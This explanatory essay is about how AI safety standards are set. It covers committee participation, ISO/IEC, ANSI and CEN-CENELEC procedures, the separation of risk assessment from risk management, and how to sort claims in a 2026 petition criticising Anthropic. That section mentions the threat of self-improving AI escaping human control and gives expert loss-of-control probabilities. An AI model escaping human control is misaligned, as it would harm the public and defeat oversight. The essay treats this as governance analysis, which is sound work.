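# How AI safety standard-setting should weigh technical evaluators, advocacy groups and generalists

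## Who takes part in setting AI safety standards, and what a standard decides

An AI safety standard is a published document that sets requirements for an AI system or the organisation behind it, or methods for checking them. One standard might describe how to test a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Another might list the records a developer has to keep, or the steps it has to take after an accident. Committees write most standards, with members from AI companies, testing firms, universities, ministries and campaigning organisations. Whoever convenes a committee has to decide who gets a seat, who gets a vote and who may only send comments. Those choices matter more now that governments rely on standards for the detail of their AI laws.

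A standards body is any organisation that writes or adopts standards. Two of the best known, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are private. The two run a joint committee on AI, and their members are national standards organisations. Other standards bodies belong to governments, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) describes how one of NIST's laboratories gathers evidence of agreement on a national standard.

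### What a standard is, and how it comes to bind

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" (Electropedia, *standard*, 2013). The European Union's standardisation regulation (2024) adds that compliance is not compulsory, which is the main difference from a law. The state can punish a company for breaking a law, but the company may ignore a standard unless something else gives it force.

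An evaluation tests a particular system at a particular time and produces a finding, such as that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks. A standard can prescribe how to run such a test or what score is acceptable, but it does not contain findings about any model.

Some types of standard need more science than others. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief on government testing bodies, sorts standards by purpose into terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. A committee can agree on terms or record-keeping without knowing how to measure danger, but a performance standard needs a measurement that works. The brief summarises a NIST plan that listed shared testing practices among the topics ready for standardisation, and methods for explaining a model's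 behaviour among those still needing basic research.

A voluntary standard can gain legal force when a law refers to it. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an essay on standards for advanced AI, describe how this usually happens in the United States. Safety specialists in an industry converge on good practice, a private standards body turns part of it into a standard, and the government then writes that standard into domestic law, a step lawyers call incorporation by reference. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), give several reasons why lawmakers delegate this work to standard-setters. They have technical knowledge that legislators lack, and they can update a document more easily than a parliament can amend a statute. Politicians may also be glad to have a sensitive question settled out of public view, which is a reason to examine closely who sits on the committee.

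The EU relies heavily on a presumption of compliance. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a "harmonised standard". Once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Article 40 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies this scheme to AI (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The standard is optional, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show by other evidence that it meets the law, so following the standard tends to become the easiest way to comply.

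Courts can use a standard even where no statute mentions it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) explains that a standard can serve as a reference for "reasonable" behaviour, so complying gives a company some protection when an injured person sues. In medical malpractice trials, however, someone who followed a standard may still be liable, and expert witnesses commonly help the court work out what conduct would have been reasonable. Public buyers can also require a supplier to follow a standard as a condition of a contract.

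### The three groups and the developers

Technical evaluators are the people and organisations that test AI systems or audit their developers' safety practices. They know what a test can detect, how much a score changes when the tester tries harder or gives the model better tools, and which published results deserve little trust. Some are commercial firms or non-profits, and others are government AI safety institutes, which, according to the brief on those institutes, combine in-house expertise with the credibility of a public body. Evaluators have interests too. A firm that sells tests gains when a standard makes tests mandatory, and gains more if the standard prescribes the method the firm already uses. An evaluator that depends on developers for fees or access to models has a reason not to offend them.

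An advocacy group speaks for a cause or for affected people, such as consumers, workers or those worried about catastrophic risk. Its staff may know how people are harmed in practice, which complaints go unanswered, and what the people exposed to a risk think of it. They want protection for those they represent, and may care little about the burden on others. A group that raises money by warning about one danger also has an incentive to keep that danger the top priority.

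Generalists, such as forecasters, columnists and policy analysts, work across many fields and do not test AI systems. They can explain how other industries handled a similar problem, or notice an assumption that all the specialists share. Many have no direct financial stake in the result, but they have political outlooks and reputations to defend, especially if they have predicted disaster in print or ridiculed the idea. They are also the participants most likely to get a technical detail wrong.

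AI developers supply much of the expertise and have the largest commercial stake. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that people with the right technical knowledge for standards work usually already have jobs in industry, and O'Keefe and colleagues list industry capture among the drawbacks of private standard-setting because industry employees fill so many of the seats. Developers know how they trained a model, what their unpublished tests found, and which precautions are feasible and what they cost. They want requirements that match what they already do, and a large developer may not mind a requirement that a smaller rival cannot afford. But developers also have reasons to support standards, since they want clear rules and have their own reasons to limit accidents, even if the risks that worry them differ from the ones that worry everybody else.

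These are all roles, and one person can hold several. An engineer might test models for an auditing firm, advise a campaign group at weekends and write a newspaper column. The due process rules of the American National Standards Institute, ANSI (2025), typically classify voting members by the interests of the employer or sponsor they represent, and members must disclose outside funding that might change their classification. If a developer paid for the engineer's place on a committee, the engineer would normally count as a producer, regardless of the views in the column. ANSI has categories for producers, users and general interest, with optional ones for consumers, labour, testing laboratories and others, and uses them to judge whether one interest holds too many seats. The "general interest" category is only for people who fit no other category, so it would include many generalists along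 with very different kinds of members.

### From proposal to appeal

ISO and IEC now share one rulebook for their technical work, *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). In May, ISO (2026) told its committees that the new edition would apply from 5 October 2026 and that a project would have 36 months to reach approval, with one extension of up to a year possible for an international standard.

Only national bodies vote in this system. On each committee, a country can be a voting member or an observer. Observers receive documents, attend meetings and may comment. Companies, charities and individuals can take part through their national body, which must consider all relevant interests in its country. They can also take part through an organisation with liaison status, which cannot vote.

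| Step | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's voting members, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of votes, and experts from at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size |
| Drafting | The working group | Consensus among its experts |
| Committee draft | The chair, after 8 to 16 weeks of comments | Consensus among voting members, as the chair judges it |
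| Enquiry draft | All national bodies, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of voting members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies, over six weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft |

Whoever proposes a standard has an early advantage. They nominate a project leader and should supply a first draft, or at least an outline, so a text often exists before most participants join. Expanding the scope later requires a two-thirds vote.

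A working group of experts then writes the draft. National bodies appoint most of these experts, who act in a personal capacity. A convenor may invite a guest to at most two meetings, after which the guest needs an appointment to attend. Some liaison organisations can also send experts. Category A organisations may propose new standards, and their experts may lead the drafting, while a category C organisation joins a single working group and cannot lead it. Both must be non-profit and have a process for consulting those they represent, and category A organisations must also have a membership that spans a broad region. A large consumer federation could qualify, but a commercial testing firm or an individual columnist could not and would have to persuade a national body to appoint them.

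When the draft goes to the full committee, members comment on it in writing. The committee must respond to every comment but need not accept any. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which in standards work means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection comes from an important enough part of the interests concerned to count as sustained opposition. Even then, they only have to try in good faith to resolve it, so nobody has a veto.

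Under the ISO/IEC rules, outsiders normally comment on a draft through a national body, while ANSI publishes notice of a draft and takes comments directly. Everyone who objects gets a written answer with reasons, and unresolved objections go to the voting members, who may change their votes. Any substantive change to the draft goes out for public comment again.

Votes on the enquiry and final drafts can block a text but are a clumsy way to edit it. A national body cannot vote yes on condition that a sentence changes, and its no vote counts only if it gives technical reasons. A country that just thinks the remaining risk is too high must therefore state its objection in technical terms, which favours countries with access to evaluators. By the final ballot, no technical changes are possible, and comments are held for the next revision.

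Appeals are the last stage of the process and have the least influence on a standard's wording. At ISO and IEC, only national bodies can appeal, and they must do so within eight weeks of a decision. They may argue that a committee broke the rules or acted against trade, safety, health or the environment, but an appeal over a draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to the organisations' reputation. ANSI allows procedural appeals from any directly and materially interested party whom an action has harmed, and the person appealing bears the burden of proof.

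Of these forms of participation, a seat in the working group probably gives the most influence over the text, especially to the person who drafts it. This is an inference from the rules, not a measured effect. The working group writes the wording that everyone else reacts to, and comments from later stages normally return to the same group, so commenters are asking its members to change their own text. Voters can block a draft if more than a quarter of the votes go against it, but they still need someone in the group to write any changes they want.

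Who can take part in practice depends on money and access to drafts. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to membership fees, drafts that outsiders usually cannot see, and finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds each. A developer can assign an employee to a three-year project, but a small charity has to find a grant to do the same. Public funding can narrow this gap, and the EU pays for some advocacy organisations to take part. Journalists may not attend ISO/IEC meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on what others argued there. These confidentiality rules put advocacy groups and columnists at a particular disadvantage, because publicity is the tool they use best.

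### The decisions inside one clause

Suppose a drafting group writes, "A model must be tested for dangerous capabilities before release." Hardly anyone would object to this sentence, but to apply it, someone has to settle at least the following questions.

- Does "a model" include a modified copy of one that has already passed? Does the test cover the bare model, or the product with its tools and filters?
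- Is "must" the right verb? ANSI counts a switch between "shall" and "should" as a substantive change, because it turns a requirement into advice or the reverse.
- Who does the testing: the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator or a government institute? Who pays, and who chooses the tester?
- How many attempts does the tester make, with how much computing power and skill, and what margin of error is tolerable?
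- Which harms are "dangerous", how severe do they have to be, and to whom? Is the comparison with a person who has no help, or with one who has a search engine?
- Are the relevant "capabilities" those the model shows with its safeguards switched off, or those an ordinary user could reach?
- How long "before"? Does each update start the clock again?
- Is it "release" when a developer gives the model to a few chosen customers, or puts it to work inside the company?

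The clause also has no pass mark. A developer could run the test, find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still comply. The drafters could add a metric and a score that the model must not exceed, or they could list possible metrics and leave the choice open. Some of these decisions depend on evidence, others depend on how much risk people should have to accept, and several, like the margin of error, depend on both. The developer initially makes any decision that the working group leaves open.

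## Which questions belong to science and which to policy

Regulators of toxic chemicals have already had to separate the same mixture of evidence and judgement. In the 1970s, better tests kept revealing substances that might cause cancer, and many American decisions to restrict one led to a bitter argument about the science. Congress asked for a study of whether the people who assess a danger should be separate from the people who decide what to do about it. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators often call the Red Book.

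### What the 1983 report asked for

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* divides a regulatory decision into two parts. Risk assessment uses the available facts to describe how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management weighs the possible responses and chooses one, considering the assessment, engineering data, and social, economic and political concerns.

A risk assessment has up to four steps. The committee wrote only about health hazards, mainly chemicals, so the right-hand column is an adaptation.

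| Step | For a chemical | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Does it cause the disease? | Can it help with a serious cyberattack? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the chance of disease rise with the dose? | How does the chance of a successful attack rise with the attacker's skill and use of the model? |
| Exposure assessment | How many people come into contact with it, and how much? | Who can reach the model, and with which safeguards switched on? |
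| Risk characterisation | How big is the overall risk, and how uncertain? | The same |

This division suggests two kinds of authority. Authority over the science is the right to settle what is true, how likely it is and how well anyone can measure it. Authority over the policy response is the right to decide how much risk is acceptable, who bears it and what must be done. On a simple reading, technical evaluators would hold the first, and elected officials would hold the second after hearing from advocacy groups and everyone else.

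The committee asked for less than this. It wanted regulators to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing a response, mostly through written explanations and guidelines. Each assessment would explain why the assessors chose one method of inference over another, and independent scientists would review major assessments. A permanent expert board would draft and revise a single set of guidelines on these choices for all federal agencies to follow.

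But the committee rejected moving risk assessment to a separate organisation. It had compared several agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure. It thought a separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and that the basic problem was a shortage of data, which no reorganisation would fix. European food regulators later did split the two jobs between organisations.

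The committee also accepted that policy choices enter the assessment itself. It counted 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where an assessor has to choose how to bridge a gap in the evidence. For example, the assessor must decide whether benign tumours count as signs of cancer, what level of statistical significance makes a result positive, and whether to report a best estimate or a cautious upper limit.

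Such choices can change the answer enormously. An earlier Research Council study had used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of one chemical that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The answers were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so by the strictest model a safe dose is 90 times smaller than by the most lenient. (The 1983 report's own comment on which model is stricter has it backwards.)

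The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the larger decision about what to do. It worried that an assessor could pick the cautious option each time for a chemical they wanted to ban, and the relaxed options for one that the agency preferred to leave alone. Guidelines that an agency adopts before it knows which product is under review make this harder. So does a standard that fixes the test method before anyone has seen the model's results.

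### The argument from the cost of error

Philosophers had been arguing about such choices for thirty years by then. If values belong inside the science as well as in the decision that follows it, evaluators cannot hand over a purely factual finding. Richard Rudner's "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) argues from five premises that values do belong inside the science.

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
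2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis about the world completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore judged the evidence to be strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values.

If all five are true, scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, even when they carefully keep their politics out of it. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A sensible person would want much better evidence about the drug than about the buckles.

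Richard Jeffrey attacked the first premise in 1956, arguing that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of evidence is right for both. A scientist therefore serves both the doctor and the vet better by reporting the probability that the batch is safe than by simply declaring it safe.

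Rudner had anticipated this, and argued that reporting a probability of 4% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 4%. His argument is not very convincing on its own, because people can bet at particular odds without first accepting a theory about the odds.

Heather Douglas gave a better answer in a 2000 article on "inductive risk", the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argues that scientists make decisions that could turn out wrong long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reached different conclusions about how many rats had tumours. They had to decide how to classify each borderline slide. Calling too many cancerous risks needless regulation, and calling too few risks needless deaths. Those decisions affect the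 counts that a statistician later uses to calculate a probability.

AI evaluators also have to judge borderline cases. Suppose a model completes 8 of 20 hacking tasks, and in another 4 it finds the security flaw but fails to exploit it. Its score is 40% if the near misses count as failures and 60% if they count as successes. An evaluator could honestly report either score, but one who is mainly worried about missing a dangerous model will lean towards 60%, and that choice will affect everything later calculated from the score.

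Douglas says values can properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but must not take the place of evidence. So an evaluator may insist on extra tests before calling a model harmless, because a mistake could kill people, but may not report that a model is dangerous just because they want it delayed.

Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in 2013, arguing that scientists can hedge by reporting a range so wide that nobody could reasonably doubt it. Our evaluator could publish both scores and the reason they differ. This is good practice and removes much of the problem, but not all of it. "Somewhere between 0.03 and 2.7 parts per billion" may be honest, but if a regulator has to print a single limit, someone still has to choose it. An evaluator also cannot list every small decision behind a large test. On balance, Jeffrey seems right about the last step, since evaluators can report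 a probability without declaring a model safe. Douglas is right that the earlier steps contain choices that somebody other than the evaluator should at least be able to see.

### Working out the limit

With some simple arithmetic we can see how much Jeffrey's division of labour can do. Suppose a developer must either release a model or hold it back, and the model is either safe or dangerous. Holding back a safe model costs F, in lost benefits. Releasing a dangerous one costs D. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of pD, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Release is right only when

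pD < (1 − p)F, which means p < F/(F + D).

Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one should release a model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 1%. For someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad, the limit is 10%. If an evaluator estimates the probability at 4%, the first person should hold the model back and the second should release it. They already agree on the science, so a second evaluator who confirmed the 4% would not bring them closer to agreeing on the decision.

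The formula does narrow down what they disagree about. At 4%, the two options are equally good when D is 24 times F. Whoever holds authority over the policy response must then judge whether the disaster would be more or less than 24 times as bad as the needless delay, and knowing how to test models doesn't help much with that judgment.

An evaluator who builds caution into the estimate in effect makes the policy decision. Suppose the best estimate is 4%, but the evaluator reports only an upper bound of 12% to be on the safe side. The person with the 10% limit now holds the model back. The evaluator has also counted the same worry twice, because D already includes how bad the disaster would be. Reporting the two numbers, clearly labelled, avoids both problems.

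Evaluators also need to know roughly where the limit is before they plan their tests. If the plausible range is 2% to 6%, narrowing it wastes money when the limit is 1% or 10%, because the whole range already falls on one side of the limit. If the limit is 5%, narrowing the range could change the decision. This is a practical reason for evaluators and the people who set the limit to talk, as the 1983 committee wanted.

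Developers may reach a different answer from the public even when both accept the same facts and estimate of the harm. Suppose a dangerous release would do 99 units of damage, but the developer would have to pay for only 9 of them. The developer would then accept up to a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, while the public would accept only 1%, so the developer would release a model with a 4% chance. That is a good reason not to let developers set the limit, however much they know about their models.

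The formula also adds up losses without regard to who bears them, and people may object to a risk that others impose on them even if the total benefit is larger. It is of little use when D is extremely large. Anyone who thinks the worst case is a million times as bad as a delay gets a risk limit of about one in a million, and no existing test can show that an AI model is that safe.

### Who counts as an expert

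Giving evaluators authority over the science raises the question of who else has relevant knowledge. The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans addressed this question in "The Third Wave of Science Studies" (2002). They accepted that people without scientific credentials sometimes know important things, but thought their colleagues had not explained where participation in technical decisions should stop.

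Their answer depends on two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. People with interactional expertise can discuss that work with specialists and understand the answers, but cannot do it themselves. Collins later tested the second idea, after decades of studying physicists who look for gravitational waves. He and one of those physicists answered the same written questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell them apart. Seven could not, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

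Experience matters more than credentials in this scheme. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive fallout over the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, government scientists kept sheep in fenced plots to test a soil treatment. The local farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens. They were right, and the scientists abandoned the experiment. Collins and Evans classify the farmers as experts without certificates. Some of the AIDS activists who helped design clinical trials are another example.

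For AI standards, this means that the group someone belongs to is an imperfect guide to their expertise. Most technical evaluators have contributory expertise in testing, but not necessarily in how a hospital or a bank would use a model. An advocacy group that has handled thousands of complaints about automated benefit decisions may have contributory expertise in how those systems fail. A columnist who has spent years talking to evaluators could have interactional expertise, but one who has only read a few press releases has neither kind.

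Collins and Evans also divide a dispute into a technical phase, in which only people with relevant expertise should count, and a political phase, in which everyone with a stake should count and experts should get no extra weight. This is close to the distinction between the two kinds of authority and has the same difficulty, because someone must first decide which phase a question belongs to.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use scientific advice, thinks this decision is itself political. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about scientific advisers to American regulators, she argues that people negotiate the boundary between science and policy. Getting a question labelled "scientific" leaves it to scientists to decide, so the parties fight over labels. The background to the 1983 report fits this account. One of the proposals for a central science panel came from the American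 Industrial Health Council, which spoke for the companies facing regulation.

The same temptation exists in AI standards. A developer whose engineers fill the working group has reason to call the pass mark a technical detail, while a campaign group with no engineers has reason to call the whole test political. ISO and IEC add to the temptation by requiring technical reasons for a no vote.

The distinction between science and policy is still useful if Jasanoff is right. People negotiated over how to classify a borderline tumour in a rat, but not over whether the rat had died. She also found that scientific advice tended to succeed politically when advisers and officials had some room to work out together where science ended and policy began. It would be a mistake to let whoever convenes the committee settle that boundary alone, once, at the start.

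The Research Council came to a similar view in *Understanding Risk* (1996). The 1983 model could suggest that scientists should finish the assessment and then hand it to officials. The Council thought this often produced careful answers to questions nobody had asked. It recommended alternating between analysis, which uses methods that experts can check and repeat, and deliberation, in which officials, scientists and affected people discuss what matters and try to persuade one another.

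For the testing clause in the previous section, everyone might first discuss which harms are worth testing for. Evaluators then report which of them they can measure and how well. The wider group considers the results. If no good test exists for the harm that worries it most, it decides whether to accept a weaker test or require some other precaution. The evaluators then estimate what each option would achieve. It is fairly clear at each stage who should know the answer, but every group stays involved throughout.

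This approach is slow. Well-funded participants can attend every round, and anyone who prefers the status quo can delay a decision by asking for another. The 1996 committee accepted that many routine decisions do not need this approach and that the responsible agency must still make the final decision. Its recommendation rests on case studies and its members' judgement, not on an experiment comparing decisions made in different ways.

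### Sorting the claims about Anthropic

Claims are rarely labelled as science or policy. On 18 November 2026, the day before the AI developer Anthropic began trading on the stock market, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement is advocacy, not a proposed standard, but a standards committee will hear similar claims from its own members and commenters. Its three sentences contain at least seven claims.

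| Claim | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself could concentrate power and escape human control | Predictive | AI research, and knowledge of how companies and states gain power |
| Anthropic is racing to build it first | Factual | The company's plans, spending and schedule |
| It uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public | Factual | Its filings, recruitment and advertising |
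| It has quietly weakened its safety pledges | Factual | The old and new texts |
| It has lobbied for self-serving regulation | Factual, with a judgement about motive | Draft bills and lobbying records |
| It is "not a safe AI company" | Mixed | All of the above, plus a limit on acceptable risk |
| People must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power" | Policy | Law, ethics and the views of those who bear the risk |

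The claim about pledges is the easiest to check. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause on its own if those protections were missing, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, so the pledge did get weaker. The claim that Anthropic did this "quietly" is harder to defend, since it published the new version, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes. Other companies also backed away from their promises, judging by Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

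The evidence about racing is mixed. In its filing for investors, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, and Mint reports that Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research on future ones. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own recent pauses in testing and release. A company can take a six-week break and still be racing, so before a standard could use the word, its drafters would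 have to say what schedule or level of precaution counts as racing.

The lobbying claim concerns both what Anthropic lobbied for and why. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than a rival bill and argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had long advocated into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this reply, arguing that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. On 30 November, after the CAIS statement, Anthropic's chief executive,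 Dario Amodei, proposed tougher rules, including mandatory testing and a power to block training in some circumstances. Lawyers can say what each text would do, but that does not settle whether a rule is "self-serving", because a rule can suit a company and still be good for the public.

The prediction in the first sentence is only that AI "could" escape control, which almost anyone can accept. To use it in the formula for releasing a model, a committee would need a probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%, in a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Fortune (2026) compares this with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was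 specifically about losing control. The survey did not ask about a single decade, so its figures are not directly comparable with Hubinger's. All of these figures are personal judgements, not test results. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the insiders' warnings seriously but called them impossible to validate.

Even a reliable probability would not settle whether Anthropic should stop, because the formula assumed that holding a model back prevents the disaster. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would release something equally dangerous anyway, holding back averts only a tenth of the expected damage. With F at 1 and D at 99, the limit rises from 1% to about 9%. The 90% would be a forecast about companies and governments, which an economist or policy analyst may be better placed to make than someone who tests models. Every company in a race can use this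 argument, so the forecast should come from someone outside the race.

The petition had at least 80 signatories at first, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 six days later, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026). The signatories have expertise relevant to different claims. Judea Pearl, Thomas Dietterich and Stephen Casper work on AI, so their views on whether people could lose control of it deserve some weight, though as outsiders they are unlikely to have seen Anthropic's unreleased models. The economist Oliver Hart won a Nobel prize for work on contracts, which bears on how much a promise is worth when the company that made it can rewrite it. The legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig can read a draft bill better than most evaluators can.

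Several signatories are eminent in fields further from AI. The mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard, both Fields Medalists, can judge how good AI has become at mathematics, which is relevant to the pace of progress, but their expertise doesn't help them establish what Anthropic did in Washington. Moral philosophers such as Jeff McMahan can help work out when imposing a risk on others is reckless, but they have no more right than anyone else to decide how much risk the public should accept. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, speaks for people with a direct interest in how AI companies behave, so her view counts on the policy claim whether or not she can predict what AI will do.

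Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. He has useful knowledge of how such companies work, but he may also have a reason to want a rival's reputation to fall.

The signatories disagree about what AI will do. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, points out that they include both accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and safety researchers who fear it. Both groups could sign because the accusation in the first sentence is that Anthropic ignored its own warning about self-improving AI. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can still object to that. The coalition's unusual breadth is therefore evidence of wide distrust of the company, but not of wide agreement that AI will escape control.

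As Exame observes, the letter declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" is about the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. "Safe" could mean safer than competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes such comparisons by grading and ranking developers, although the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the letter and so is not a neutral judge of this dispute. "Safe" could also mean that the risk is below some acceptable limit, in which case a company could top every ranking and still fail. A standards committee would have to choose between these meanings, and under the second it would also have to set the limit.

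The number of signatures matters more for some claims than for others. Each person who signs to reject a risk adds evidence about what the public will accept, though the signatories aren't a representative sample. Extra signatures add much less support to the claim about the pledges, because most signatories will have relied on the same few documents, and one person could settle the question by carefully comparing the old and new policies.

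## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

In the EU, one committee must turn the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into requirements that a company can check. A system is high-risk if, for example, it sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or helps to run a power grid. Its provider must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias and make the system accurate enough for its purpose. The Act rarely specifies how far a provider must go. Article 9, for example, requires that the risks left after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't define an acceptable level or state who decides.

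The committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. They set it up in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Its members decide how a company should measure accuracy or bias, which is a scientific question. Where the law sets no limit on inaccuracy or bias, they also face a policy question, and can either set a limit or let the company decide.

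### What the Commission can and cannot do

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. Regulation 1025/2012 now sets out the procedure. The Commission first requested standards for AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and revised the request in 2025. The request covers risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the procedure for checking compliance, all for high-risk systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate code of practice.

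In February 2026 the European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, five of them from the unit of the EU's AI Office that supervises how the Act is put into practice. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

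Officials can still catch a bad draft early. In February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed every draft then in progress and found problems with the level of technical detail, structure, scope and how the standards fitted together. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, for instance, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. These criteria are sensible, but they favour harms that evaluators already know how to measure. It is much easier to write a reproducible test for errors in face recognition than for the pressure that monitoring software puts on a warehouse worker.

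Once a standard is finished, the Commission can refuse to cite it. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail, although it told the Ombudsman it was not planning to.

The Commission says these powers do not allow it to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the right procedure and matches the law. It can reject a draft that ignores bias, but it would have more trouble rejecting one that sets a lenient limit on bias, because the Act contains no number to compare that limit with.

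Many companies hoped to satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management with ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. ISO standards of this type define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants and none of them ever finds out, the company's objectives are in little danger, but the applicants have suffered the kind of harm the Act addresses. The European Commission found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and ruled the international standard unsuitable, so JTC 21 had to write a European one. The seemingly technical ISO definition contained a choice about whose losses count, and officials could overrule it because legislators had already made that choice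 clearly in the Act.

### Who votes and who may only speak

JTC 21 works much like the ISO/IEC committees, with national bodies appointing the drafting experts and casting all the votes. A finished draft goes to public enquiry and then normally to a formal vote. Under the rules of CEN and CENELEC, a draft passes if at least 55% of the bodies voting approve it and the approving bodies represent at least 65% of the population of the countries voting. Each country forms its position in a national committee, so a charity that wants to influence the German vote has to join the German committee.

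Few charities could do that in 34 countries. Regulation 1025/2012 therefore gives a special position to European organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. People in the field call them "Annex III organisations", after the annex that lists the criteria they must meet. CEN and CENELEC must make it easier for them to propose new work, join technical discussions, comment on drafts and help revise published standards. Neither the regulation nor the rules of CEN and CENELEC give them a vote.

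The EU pays these organisations to take part. The table combines the posts and grants that the European Commission reported. The grant figures are yearly averages for work on all standards, from toys to lifts, and its reply does not give a separate figure for AI.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Part in JTC 21 | Average EU grant a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | Convenes Working Group 2 | €1.65 million |
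| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group | €1.37 million |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | Follows the work but seldom joins technical discussions | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups | €366,000 |

Working Group 2 handles the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system complies). Its convenor runs the meetings and judges when the experts have reached consensus. This role probably carries more influence than a vote on the finished text. But Small Business Standards (SBS) represents businesses, some of which sell AI. Its members may distrust Microsoft as much as any trade union does and still want light requirements, because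 small firms have fewer people to do the paperwork.

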